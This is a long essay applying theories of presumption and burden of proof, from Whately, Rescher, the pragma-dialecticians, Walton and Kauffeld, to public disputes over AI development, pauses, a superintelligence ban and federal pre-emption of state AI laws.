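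In October 2025 Sam Altman announced that OpenAI aimed to have an automated AI researcher, a system that can do AI research by itself, by March 2028. He warned that the company might miss this goal. OpenAI repeated the date in *Research acceleration* (2026). Announcing a goal attacks nobody's position, at least on the surface, so under Cronkhite's rule the burden fell on the first person who objected. It would also fall on the employees who wrote a July 2026 letter on pacing the frontier, because asking companies to slow down attacks their current pace.

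The employees could reply that the companies started it. A plan to automate AI research challenges the view that people should stay in charge of that research, whether or not Altman meant it to. A defender of the companies can then point to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which warned about the technology in 2014, before OpenAI existed. Each side can find an earlier remark, and nobody keeps a record that would show who began.

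A company that builds without announcing anything attacks no position, so it never acquires a burden of proof under this rule. This is a serious fault, because the heaviest burden then falls on people who speak openly.

Godden and Walton make a different objection, that the word "presumption" is redundant if having the presumption means only that somebody else has the burden. Fred Kauffeld, who taught communication at Edgewood College in Wisconsin, also denied that presumption and burden always go together. In *The Ordinary Practice Of Presuming And Presumption* (2002), he gives the example of a committee that must support its recommendations although nobody presumes in favour of any alternative. Similarly, OpenAI could have to give reasons for its 2028 target even if there is no presumption in favour of a ban.

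### What listeners expect

Cronkhite's rule does have some support as a description of how people judge arguments. In *Informal Reasoning and Burden of Proof* (1996), psychologists Jeremy Bailenson and Lance Rips gave people short written disputes between two speakers and asked which speaker had the greater burden of proof. Making the first claim increased a speaker's burden, and ending with a challenge such as "What's your evidence?" sometimes reduced it.

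Bailenson and Rips (1997), in *Claim Strength and Burden of Proof*, controlled for the possibility that first speakers had made weaker claims. They wrote two versions of nine disputes, each six statements long, on subjects such as politics, entertainment and college life. In a dispute over abortion, Ted opens one version by saying that it should be legal, and Ron opens the other by saying that it should not. Only the order of the claims differs between the versions.

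Forty-eight people read the two-sided disputes and said which speaker had "got more to do" to prove himself correct. They chose the first speaker 58 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent or so expected if order made no difference. Another 23 people rated the claims separately, in shuffled order, and found the first and second speakers' claims about equally convincing (3.96 and 3.80 on a seven-point scale).

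The effect is reliable but small, since readers gave the greater burden to the second speaker in 42 per cent of cases. The 1996 paper treats it as a possible bias that judges should guard against. The experiments therefore can't show that the first speaker ought to bear the burden. In pragma-dialectical terms, Ted and Ron have a mixed dispute, in which each must defend his own position, whoever speaks first.

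Opening claims also seemed weaker once an argument followed. People rated them 3.09 on average when they saw them alone, 2.67 in the two-sided disputes, and 2.50 when a single speaker went on to support the claim unopposed. Bailenson and Rips suggest that the later discussion makes readers doubt the claim. If so, Whately was right to warn people who hold the presumption against giving up that advantage to argue. A company that publishes a long defence of building superintelligence might raise doubts that its readers did not have before.

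Ted and Ron each speak once, and the reader can see who began. The public argument over AI has thousands of speakers, and people come to it at different points. Someone who first reads about OpenAI's target may think OpenAI has more to prove, while someone who first reads about the employees' letter may think the employees do. This is a reasonable guess from the experiments, although they did not test it. If it is right, a journalist could shift the burden a little by choosing which event to put in the opening paragraph.

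### Asking for consideration

Kauffeld (1997), in *Presumptions and the Distribution of Argumentative Burdens*, warned against hastily applying legal ideas of presumption to decisions about future policy. He looked instead at ordinary acts such as proposing and accusing, and thought that a burden of proof usually comes from what a person does by speaking.

*The Good Case For Practical Propositions* (1998) argues that people usually propose something when their listeners would otherwise think it not worth considering. To get their attention, the proposer in effect accepts the burden of proof by openly committing herself to giving reasons and answering their doubts. If she can't, she deserves criticism for wasting their time. The listeners can infer that she would not take that risk without thinking the matter through, so they have a reason to hear her out.

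Kauffeld held that a proposer must answer objections that people in the discussion have raised and that are worth considering. She can dismiss the others if she shows why they aren't worth considering. His example is the *Federalist Papers*, the letters in which Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay argued in 1787 and 1788 for the new American constitution. Hamilton promised in the first letter to answer every objection that seemed to have "any claim to your attention".

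Publius dismissed some objections because nobody could substantiate them, and others because safeguards made the danger very small. He also refused to discuss dangers that nobody could foresee in the time available. A developer could use this last rule to dismiss most worries about superintelligence, since nobody can foresee what such a machine would do. But the dangers Publius meant depended on which laws a future Congress would pass, and any constitution has to leave lawmakers some discretion. Voters could also replace a Congress that chose badly, while they might have no such remedy against a superintelligence. The rule would also apply to promised cures, since nobody can foresee those in detail either.

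If the employees who wrote about pacing the frontier asked readers to consider a slower pace, they made a proposal in Kauffeld's sense and owe those readers answers. An executive will want to know what happens if a rival doesn't slow down, and a patient may ask whether a slower pace would delay new medicines. The employees can't reply that the companies should make their case first. Godden and Wells also give proposers a burden, though a lighter one than recommenders have.

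Altman's announcement is harder to classify because he told people what OpenAI intended without asking them whether it should. If Omar tells Ruth that he has ordered the new bees, she can object, but he hasn't promised to answer her objections, as he would have if he had asked what she thought. On this reading, OpenAI made no proposal to the public. If it asked Congress to pay for the automated researcher, it would be making a proposal, and members could demand reasons.

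Van Eemeren and Houtlosser would probably ask more of Altman. On their account, whether he must defend the target first depends on what his listener expected. Someone who thought everyone expected humans to go on running AI research could fairly ask him to do so, but someone who already expected the automation could not, because the target would not upset an expectation they shared.

Kauffeld also explained how a proposer can shift the burden of proof. Once she has made a good case and answered the objections worth considering, she can demand that anyone who wants further discussion justify the delay. He feared that a group that deliberates endlessly will miss its chance to act and lose confidence in deliberation.

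Both sides in the AI dispute would like to reach this point. Amodei could claim that he has answered the objections to his plan for a slower pace, but thezvi's complaint that he never explains why he thinks AI can be built safely remains open. Supporters of a ban still have to answer Hanson's question about how it would work without a world government. Neither side can yet fairly tell the other that the time for questions is over. The demand to justify delay applies to delay in making the decision. A group can decide promptly to wait, so developers would be misapplying Kauffeld's argument if they used it against a pause itself.

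### Building without proposing

Suppose Ruth never mentions the oak and has it felled while Omar is away. She didn't ask him to consider anything, so on Kauffeld's account she never took on a proposer's duty to answer him. Omar can still complain that she should have asked. A proposer's duties protect him only if Ruth has to propose the felling before she goes ahead.

A company that builds advanced AI without announcing it is in the same position as this second Ruth, unless building counts as a tacit proposal. Kauffeld left some room for that idea in his 2002 paper, where he wrote that a speech act requires somebody to say something or do something "virtually equivalent". For example, a customer who holds up an empty glass to a barman has ordered a drink. But the customer intends the barman to understand the gesture, whereas a company that trains a model in private doesn't intend to propose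 anything to anyone.

Kauffeld (2007), in *Two views of the Necessity to Manifest Rationality in Argumentation*, gives a fuller test, which he took from the philosopher Geoffrey Warnock. A person has an obligation when three things are true:

- other people will foreseeably suffer harm if she doesn't act;
- they are counting on her to act;
- if she doesn't, she will have spoken or acted falsely.

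A silent company may meet the first condition, because people could suffer if it never explains how it controls its models. It is unlikely to meet the second, since it has given nobody a reason to count on an explanation. It doesn't meet the third, because it hasn't claimed anything. So on Kauffeld's account, building AI is not a tacit proposal, and a company that says nothing does not have a proposer's duty to defend its plans to the public.

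Few AI companies are silent, however. When OpenAI said that it would resume training only once it was confident in its new safeguards, people could rely on that, and the statement would have been false if OpenAI had resumed without them. This obliges OpenAI to do what it promised, but not to explain why anyone should build superintelligence.

Companies also make explicit proposals to investors. An investor can ask whether a model will earn money, and a company that wants the investment has good reason to answer. The answer may do nothing to reassure someone who owns no shares and fears losing control of AI. The company makes its case to investors because it needs their consent, but American law doesn't require it to seek the public's.

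People might think they can trust a company even if it says nothing. Kauffeld held that to presume something, in the everyday sense, is to assume that someone will have made it true because they would not risk resentment by failing to. We presume that a friend will collect our child from school because she wouldn't dare forget. In this sense, the public can presume that developers keep dangerous models under control.

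Godden and Walton object that we can be entitled to expect something without being justified in believing it. Their example is a soldier who has a duty to raise the flag at dawn but tends to oversleep. Similarly, after the Hugging Face breach, people are still entitled to expect developers to contain their models but have less reason to believe that developers will. Fear of resentment is also a weak safeguard against a disaster that might leave no survivors to resent it.

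Critics can still draw a silent company into the argument by accusing it. Kauffeld wrote that an accuser demands an answer and must be ready to support the charge if the accused calls for evidence. Coxon made an accusation when he said that his former employers were "gambling with our lives". Anthropic owed him a reply even if it had proposed nothing, but it could first ask him to support the charge. Outsiders may not know enough to accuse a company that works in secret, which is another reason to want the evaluators that Amodei and Altman have promised to let in.

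### Altering the world

If making a change is enough to count as a proponent, then people who build without announcing it are clearly proponents. Whately wrote only of people who propose a change, but his reason for giving them the burden of proof applies equally to someone who makes a change without proposing it. Ruth altered the garden when she felled the oak, whether or not she said anything. A company that built superintelligence in secret would also alter everyone's situation.

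Defining the status quo as a state of affairs or as a course of events decides who is proposing a change before anyone offers an argument. An automated AI researcher would be a large change from laboratories run by people, but a smaller one from the present trend, in which AI does a growing share of the work. A slower pace of AI development would leave existing models alone but change its course. Nearly everything people do changes something, even planting a rose, so the test also needs a threshold for which changes require justification, such as the grave and unavoidable danger to which supporters of a prohibition appeal.

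The side proposing a change can also switch without anyone changing their mind. When OpenAI paused training of its most capable models, that side went from those who wanted it to stop to those who wanted it to resume. If Congress passed the ban that Sanders and Casar want, the companies would have to argue for repeal and could no longer say they were merely continuing what they were already doing.

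### The federal override of state laws

The companies' allies have already proposed a change themselves by asking the federal government to override state laws on AI. One such law, California's SB 53, signed in 2025, requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the provision, and in December congressional leaders left an override of state AI laws out of the annual defence bill. President Trump then signed *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked his advisers to draft a federal law to displace them. An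 executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, so the administration would have to sue and show in court that the law is unlawful, or win a majority in Congress to displace it.

Supporters of an override argue that companies, especially small ones, can't cope with fifty different sets of rules. Opponents answer that Congress would cancel the states' protections without adequately replacing them. Both arguments deserve consideration, but they don't settle which side should have to make its case first.

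Cronkhite's rule doesn't clearly settle this case either. The states attacked the companies' freedom, and supporters of an override then attacked the states' laws, so each side can say the other attacked first. On Kauffeld's account, the members of Congress who proposed the override owed answers to the senators they needed to persuade, and they evidently failed to satisfy those senators. The burden falls on the same members if the test is who would change the law. A Californian could borrow Koopman and Frazier's argument against a pause and ask what SB 53 has broken since it took effect in January 2026.

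Thierer, who supported the ten-year moratorium, can answer that he never relied on established practice. He presumes liberty, so he holds that a law restricting developers needs a justification no matter how long it has been in force. His position is consistent, but anyone who opposes a pause only because it would change the rules can't support an override for the same reason, since an override would change them too.

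But an override lifts restrictions on companies by restricting state legislatures, which it forbids to pass or enforce certain laws, so the states can appeal to the same presumption. When both sides can claim it, it seems better to ask both for reasons. *Putting the Burden of Proof in Its Place* (2008) argues that both parties normally have a burden of proof in reasoned discussion, and that law and formal debate, where only one party has it, are exceptions.

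Who counts as proposing a change can depend on the date. New York's RAISE Act, which also regulates the most advanced models, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). If Congress overrode the act before then, supporters of the override would be asking for a change in the law, because New York had already enacted it. But companies would go on working much as they do now, so in terms of what companies do, New York would be the one that had proposed a change. Once the act is in effect, an override would change both the law and what companies have to do, so its supporters would be proposing a change in both respects.

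## Whether the theories give one answer or permit rival framings

Under New York's act, one dispute has two possible proponents, depending on whether people look at the law or at what companies do. Whately, Rescher, the pragma-dialecticians and Walton each offer a way to decide who must argue, and it is easier to see how much their theories settle when they are applied to exact sentences. "AI research and development poses an existential threat" is a claim of fact, and "the development of superintelligence should be prohibited" is a policy proposal. "This frontier training run should go ahead" is a decision about one company's attempt to train a model at least as capable as the best in existence.

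### The claim that AI is a threat

A Toronto audience voted on the claim of fact in June 2023 at the Munk Debates, a Canadian public debate series. According to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI*, Max Tegmark and Yoshua Bengio argued for the resolution, and Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued against it.

Whately would ask whether the resolution attacks an existing institution. It doesn't do so directly, because someone can think AI dangerous and still want companies to build it. That leaves his presumption against paradox, which puts the burden of proof on whoever contradicts prevailing opinion. Before the debate, 67 per cent of the audience agreed with the resolution, so in that hall the burden fell on LeCun and Mitchell, who opposed it.

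The answer could differ in other groups. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed people who came to a Harvard event about Yudkowsky and Soares's book. After the event, the 89 people who had answered both surveys gave a median estimate of 70 per cent for the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment. Soares co-wrote both the book and the survey, and people who attend an event about extinction are not typical. In the 2022 survey that Druzin and colleagues cite, over a third of AI researchers thought that AI could cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war. If the rest disagreed, the presumption among researchers was the opposite. The Future of Life Institute's poll asked Americans what policy they wanted, and someone can want a prohibition as a precaution without expecting a catastrophe.

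Whately never said whose opinion has to prevail. His account of deference favors the researchers, but he thought the counter-presumption against experts was often as strong.

Rescher's theory gives a clear answer. Tegmark and Bengio asserted the resolution, so they had to support it throughout. Once they had produced weighty evidence, LeCun and Mitchell had to reply. But if the evidence on both sides had been equally strong, the resolution would have failed.

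For the pragma-dialecticians, both pairs had a burden of proof because LeCun and Mitchell did more than doubt the other side's claim. Mitchell denied any existential risk in the foreseeable future, and LeCun said there would be none because researchers would solve the problem. The dispute was therefore mixed, and the rules of the debate settled the speaking order.

Walton would also give the two pairs equal burdens, since they defended opposite theses. He would then look at the rules, which rewarded the side that gained more support, as those of *The Great Debate* did. The Hub's *AI poses an existential threat, according to Munk Debates crowd* (2023) reports that only 3 per cent of the audience changed their minds. If that was a net move towards the opponents, support fell from 67 to 64 per cent and opposition rose from 33 to 36. In Walton's formula, a thesis that loses ground scores zero,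 so LeCun and Mitchell won by 3 points to 0 even though nearly two thirds of the audience still disagreed with them. The margin is small, and the voting system failed at the end. A reader commenting on *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* points out that some people may never have emailed their votes.

### The prohibition and the training run

A prohibition on superintelligence would be a new law and a new restriction, so both of Whately's presumptions count against it and its supporters have the burden of proof. They can answer that building a superintelligence would be a far bigger change than banning one. That is a good reason to make developers defend the claim that superintelligence should be built, but supporters of the ban must still defend their own claim.

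Rescher would also place the initial burden on the ban's supporters, because they assert that it should exist. His theory is less helpful for judging when they have met that burden, because judging plausibility doesn't settle how to weigh a lower risk of extinction against delays in curing diseases.

On the pragma-dialectical account, Miotti and Amodei both have a position to defend, and the only open question is who goes first. A proposal upsets the status quo when it asks listeners to revise an expectation they thought the speaker shared. An executive who expected development to continue can therefore ask Miotti to begin. Someone who had always assumed that no government would let a company build a machine able to kill everyone could ask the executive to begin.

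Walton would treat the ban as a matter for deliberation. Supporters would take on a burden of proof by advocating it, and developers would take one on once somebody offered evidence of grave danger. The amount of evidence each side then needs depends on the harms and benefits, which the two sides disagree about.

The training run is an even harder case. Under Whately's rule, a company can say that it has trained many models, that the law allows it to train another, and that anyone who objects should have to justify the objection. A critic can reply that this run is a change because it is meant to produce abilities no machine has had. Whately's treatment of the Protestant reformers supports the critic, but he gives no test for how different a model must be before it counts as a change.

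Rescher's answer depends on who speaks first. If the company publishes an argument for the run, it bears the burden of supporting it. If it starts the run without comment, the first assertion may come from a critic who says the run should stop, and the burden would then fall on the critic.

In pragma-dialectics, who bears the burden of proof depends on whether the company has defended its run, and on whether a critic only asks why the run is safe or also claims that it is too dangerous to allow. A critic who makes that claim bears a burden too.

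Under Walton's theory, the Hugging Face breach probably already obliges the company to offer evidence of safety, perhaps in a safety case. His advice to presume that a gun is loaded gives critics less support than it seems to, because treating an empty gun as loaded does almost no harm. Cancelling a training run means losing money and, if Bostrom is right about the benefits, possibly lives, and people disagree about whether those losses are acceptable.

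In the table, "settled" means the theory determines who has the burden once the wording is fixed, and "open" means someone must make a further choice.

| Theory | "AI research and development poses an existential threat" (Munk Debate) | "The development of superintelligence should be prohibited" | "This frontier training run should go ahead" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whately | Open: depends on whose opinion counts as prevailing | Settled: supporters of the ban | Open: depends on whether the run continues an old practice or starts a new one |
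| Rescher | Settled: Tegmark and Bengio | Settled: supporters of the ban | Open: depends on whether the company or a critic makes the first assertion |
| Pragma-dialectics | Settled: both sides, with the debate's rules fixing the order | Both sides have a burden, but who goes first is open | Open: depends on whether the company defends the run and whether critics oppose it or only question it |
| Walton | Settled: both sides equally | Open: depends on how people weigh the harms and benefits | Open: the company must offer some evidence of safety, but how much depends on the same weighing |

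No theory settles who bears the burden of proof over a training run, which is the decision that companies face most often. The theories do best on the Munk Debate because the organisers had chosen the wording, the sides and the way to win before anyone spoke. Richard Gaskins made a similar point about American courts in *Burdens of Proof in Modern Discourse* (1992). Van Eemeren and Houtlosser report that he traced the courts' authority to the integrity of their procedures rather than to any privileged access judges had to the truth.

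The settled answers also differ. Whately and Rescher require supporters of the ban to argue first, while the pragma-dialecticians require both sides to argue. Choosing a theory can therefore be a way of choosing who has the burden. A company that would rather not defend itself has a reason to prefer Whately, and its critics have a reason to prefer the pragma-dialecticians.

### Rewording the proposition

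If the Munk organisers had worded the resolution as "AI researchers will keep AI safe", Rescher would have given the burden of proof to LeCun and Mitchell, even though nobody's beliefs about AI would have changed.

The resolution was also loose enough that the speakers could use the same words to argue about different things. Ruth can say that the shed roof leaks, meaning that rain would come in if nobody patched it, and Omar can say that it doesn't, because he patches it every autumn. LeCun argued like Omar when he said there was no existential threat because people would solve the problem. Tegmark and Bengio argued that people had to recognise the threat in order to solve it. On LeCun's reading, he was claiming that the engineers would succeed, and he owed reasons for thinking so.

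The resolution also did not mention a date or a method. The speakers spent part of the evening on whether, and how soon, large language models, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, could lead to a dangerous machine. Proving that language models will never get there would not settle the resolution, since LeCun himself thought that other research, including his own, might reach human-level AI. The word "threat" leaves the probability open too. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5 per cent and someone who puts it at 95 per cent could both vote for the resolution, though they would need very different evidence to support their views.

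The philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer's *Eristische Dialektik* lists tricks people use to win arguments whether or not they are right. The first is to stretch an opponent's claim as far as it will go and shrink one's own, because a wide claim is easier to attack. His remedy was to state the point at issue exactly. Van Eemeren and Houtlosser similarly hold that a speaker may limit a claim openly at the start and so avoid having to defend anything outside it, but that a listener who exaggerates the claim commits the straw man fallacy. The signatories of the October 2025 statement may confine their demand to superintelligence, and an opponent who says they want to ban AI gives them a burden of proof they never took on.

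Another of Schopenhauer's tricks is to choose a loaded name for a change or for what it would replace. He advised a debater to call an opponent's proposed change an "innovation" (*Neuerung*), because people dislike the word, and to call what it would replace "the existing order". A debater who is proposing the change should do the reverse and describe the present arrangement with a word for an outworn custom. Schopenhauer thought this was the most common trick of all and that people used it by instinct. He considered it a subtle form of begging the question, because the speaker puts the conclusion into the name beforehand and then appears to discover it there.

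In arguments about AI, "innovation" has become a term of praise, as in Thierer's "permissionless innovation". A developer therefore gains by calling a new model an innovation, and critics want another word. Koopman and Frazier followed the second half of Schopenhauer's advice when they reproached supporters of a pause for wanting to "preserve the status quo". Calling something an innovation or the status quo doesn't establish what would change, for whom, or whether they would be better off.

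### Moving the baseline

When the standard of proof is very high, the outcome can depend on whether we treat the status quo as a state of the world or a course of events, as the 99 per cent example showed. A speaker can also move the baseline by choosing a date. Walker, in *Whately on Presumption and Burden of Proof*, accuses Whately of doing this in his own religious arguments.

Whately held that nobody had to defend infant baptism, because the reformers had found it in the church and kept it. On the authority of church tradition, however, he gave the presumption to what Jesus and the apostles had commanded, and the burden to anyone who added an article of faith. Walker points out that many theologians had relied on tradition since the seventh century. Whately should therefore have had to argue against tradition if a practice gains the presumption by its age, or for infant baptism if only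 the original commands have the presumption, since Walker finds no command for it from Jesus or the apostles.

A company could make the same mistake by treating GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, as part of the status quo that a pause would disturb, while treating California's SB 53, in force since January of that year, as a new measure that still has to be justified.

Comparison with an extreme alternative can also move the baseline. Schopenhauer's thirteenth trick is to offer people a choice between the conclusion you want and a glaring opposite, so that yours looks moderate. He wrote that grey can pass for white beside black and for black beside white. Amodei's slower pace looks like continued development beside Sobel's bill, and like a slowdown beside Huang's wish to go "as fast as we can". The Future of Life Institute's poll described the present as "unregulated development", which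 gave respondents an extreme to compare the alternatives with. That description is not quite accurate where SB 53 or the European AI Act applies.

This reframing works best against Whately, who presumes in favor of whatever is established, and Rescher, who appeals to the usual course of things. It is less effective against the pragma-dialecticians in a mixed dispute, because both sides must defend their positions whatever the baseline is.

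### Bringing in a counter-presumption

Whately used a counter-presumption himself in the House of Lords in August 1833. Jews could not sit in Parliament because members had to swear an oath that included the words "upon the true faith of a Christian". The Commons had passed a bill to remove this and other legal disabilities, and Hansard's *Emancipation of the Jews* records the Lords' debate on the bill.

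The Archbishop of Canterbury spoke against the bill. Its sponsor had asked what harm so few Jewish members could do, and the archbishop replied by asking what good they could do. "If the change were to be so inefficient, why should it be made?" he said. The archbishop correctly applied Whately's own rule for existing institutions, but he gave more weight to the principle that the religion of the state should be Christian.

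Whately, by then Archbishop of Dublin, held that the presumption was "evidently in favour" of the bill. He restated his general rule that the presumption favours existing institutions, but said he considered it reversed for restrictions and disabilities, which only necessity could justify. The bill's supporters therefore needed only to answer the objections.

Hammond's *F. H. Goldsmid and Archbishop Whately of Dublin* explains that the campaigner F. H. Goldsmid had put the burden on the bill's opponents three years earlier. Goldsmid also argued that the exclusion was an accident, because no Jews lived in England when Elizabeth I and James I made some of the laws in question, so Parliament could not have aimed those laws at them. This argument weakens the presumption for an institution, because a rule that nobody chose is hard to defend as settled wisdom. But the reformed Commons kept passing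 such bills and the Lords kept rejecting them, and most of the peers did not grant Whately the presumption he had claimed.

The rule in his speech would give AI developers the presumption both before and after a ban on superintelligence passed. Before it passes, the ban is a new restriction, and its supporters must show that it is necessary. After it passes, it is an existing institution, but because it restricts people, its supporters must still show this. The burden of proof would no longer depend on who was asking for a change in the law.

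Supporters of a ban can reply with another presumption, such as Judge Weeramantry's, that whoever creates a serious danger must show that the activity is safe. Weeramantry requires only a reasonable possibility of danger before the burden moves. Supporters can also cite Whately's speech, which recognised self-protection as a ground for restrictions, but this helps them less because Whately expected those who invoke a danger to demonstrate it. Whately never explained how to weigh one presumption against another, so each side can keep adding presumptions.

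A counter-presumption has less effect in the other theories. In Rescher's, whoever makes an assertion still bears the burden of proof, though a counter-presumption may make that burden easier to meet. The pragma-dialecticians would accept it as a starting point only if both parties did. In Walton's theory, the setting has to justify the presumption, as an emergency justifies a doctor's.

### Whether to keep the idea of presumption

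Walker concludes from the case of baptism and tradition that Whately built an arbitrary system to justify his own beliefs. Whately could perhaps have found a relevant difference between the two cases, for instance that an article of faith binds everybody's conscience. Unless he states one, Walker's complaint is fair, because other people have no reason to follow a rule that favours its author whichever way he applies it.

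Walker advises speakers to find out where their particular audience places the presumption. He thinks that both sides may have a burden, and that a speaker who only answers objections leaves listeners unable to justify their beliefs later. This is sound advice for persuading people, but as a way of deciding who ought to argue, it gives less consistent answers than Whately's rule. Bengio would hold the presumption in Toronto and lose it in a room full of Trump's advisers, and a company could gain it by choosing its audience.

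A more radical criticism is that argumentation theory can do without presumptions, because the word covers several things that already have better names. Some so-called presumptions, such as the presumption that a speaker is being truthful, are conditions for having a conversation at all. Others are general rules of inference, including institutional ones such as the rule that courts must treat the accused as innocent until the prosecution proves guilt. The rest are conclusions that people have reached by argument and can now use as premises.

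The criticism suggests asking anyone who claims the presumption in a dispute over AI what they mean by it. A company that claims it for development may mean that American law allows training runs, which is true and easy to check. It may instead mean that freedom to invent has served people well, which is the conclusion of an argument that critics can ask to hear. If the company means neither, it has only expressed a preference that the other side argue first.

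People who drop the word "presumption" altogether still need a rule for what happens when the arguments don't settle a dispute, and a burden of proof provides one. Where a law or an agreed procedure already provides that rule, they can cite it and leave presumption out.

### What limits reframing

People have less freedom to reframe a dispute as they commit themselves to starting points. Van Eemeren and Houtlosser hold that parties may not simply revoke a starting point they have openly agreed to. To withdraw it, they must show by counter-evidence that it is unacceptable. They may reject a starting point that others only read into the context, unless the context does imply it. Either party can use an agreed starting point in attack or defence.

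Some cells marked "open" in the table are therefore less open for particular companies. OpenAI made its return to training conditional on additional safeguards, so it can't fairly ask critics to prove a new run unsafe before it has explained what those safeguards are. Anthropic has reportedly told people to assume that future AI systems are extremely dangerous until proven otherwise, so a critic can ask it to prove first that they aren't. Neither commitment binds xAI. Critics have commitments too. Miotti calls ordinary AI vital for defence and science, so he can't support his ban with an argument that would forbid all AI.

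Refusing to argue is also a recognised fallacy. Van Eemeren and Houtlosser count it as evasion when someone declines, without a valid reason, to defend a position they have taken, or protects it with phrases like "it is clear that" and "I assure you". *I Don’t Have Anything To Prove Here* (2002) tested whether ordinary people agree. Seventy Dutch pupils aged 17 and 18 read 32 short dialogues and rated the last speaker's reply from 1 (very unreasonable) to 7 (very reasonable). In one dialogue, Eric wants to raise the speed limit from 120 to 150 kilometres an hour, and Peter wants to keep it at 120. When Eric asks why, Peter says that Eric should explain why it ought to be 150.

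Peter is defending an existing arrangement, but because a speed limit restricts people, the rule in Whately's speech would require him to show that the limit is necessary. The pupils judged replies of this kind unreasonable, whereas they rated ordinary reasonable dialogues about 5.7 on average. They were more lenient when the speaker was defending the existing arrangement or a common belief than when neither side had a presumption. They had no objection when somebody accused of cheating on a partner left the proof to the accuser. The pupils therefore seemed to treat presumption as a partial excuse for the evasion, and a company that manages to present itself as the defender of the status quo may be judged more leniently too. But the pupils were judging two-line exchanges about everyday subjects, and readers of a long public dispute may judge differently.

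Anyone who accuses an opponent of evasion must also support that accusation. Thezvi did this when he named the claim that Amodei had left undefended, that people can build AI safely. The missing defence would not show that safe AI is impossible, because one side's failure to prove its position doesn't prove the opposite. Van Eemeren and Houtlosser make an exception when somebody must decide at once and has no better way to proceed. A director who has to approve or cancel a training run tonight may have to treat missing evidence of safety as a reason to cancel, without concluding that the run is dangerous.

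Another check works even on people who have made no commitments. We can ask them to state their rule without naming either side, and then ask whether they accept it where it helps their opponents. Someone who says that whoever wants a change must justify it has to apply this rule both to building superintelligence and to the federal override of state AI laws. Someone who says that whoever might cause irreversible harm must first prove safety has to apply that rule to a ban on superintelligence too. Hanson and others fear that a ban would lead to a world government nobody could remove, and the deaths of people waiting for a delayed cure would also be irreversible. A supporter of the ban can accept the rule and meet it, for example by proposing an independent body with the power to review the ban and end it.

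Whately put a test like this to his fellow peers in 1833. He admitted that in the abstract he could not approve of Jews legislating for a Christian church. But Parliament already let Roman Catholics and Presbyterians legislate for a church that was not theirs, and he argued that peers who accepted this could not exclude Jews on the same ground. The Archbishop of Canterbury had argued that the cases differed because Judaism positively contradicted Christianity. Whately replied that this difference favored admitting Jews, since Christian sects had interfered with each other's worship far more than Jews had. The test left the two archbishops arguing about whether a particular difference mattered.

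The test concerns which rule a person accepts now. It does not require people to prove that their view is consistent with something they said earlier, a demand that van Eemeren and Houtlosser treat as a fallacy. Amodei rejected a pause in 2023 and now argues for a slower pace, but he can pass the test if he would apply his current reasons to Anthropic as readily as to its rivals.

The test can expose people who change rules to suit themselves, but it can't settle a dispute between two people who each keep to one rule. Suppose Ruth says that Omar must justify his new bees because he is the one changing the garden, and then says that he must justify keeping the oak she wants to fell. She has used two rules. If Omar asks her to pick one and she answers that whoever exposes a neighbour to danger must justify it, she passes, because that rule covers both the bees and the cracking wall. Omar may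 believe just as consistently that people should be free to do as they like in a garden until somebody proves harm. They would then have to argue about how dangerous the bees are and how much danger a neighbour should have to accept.
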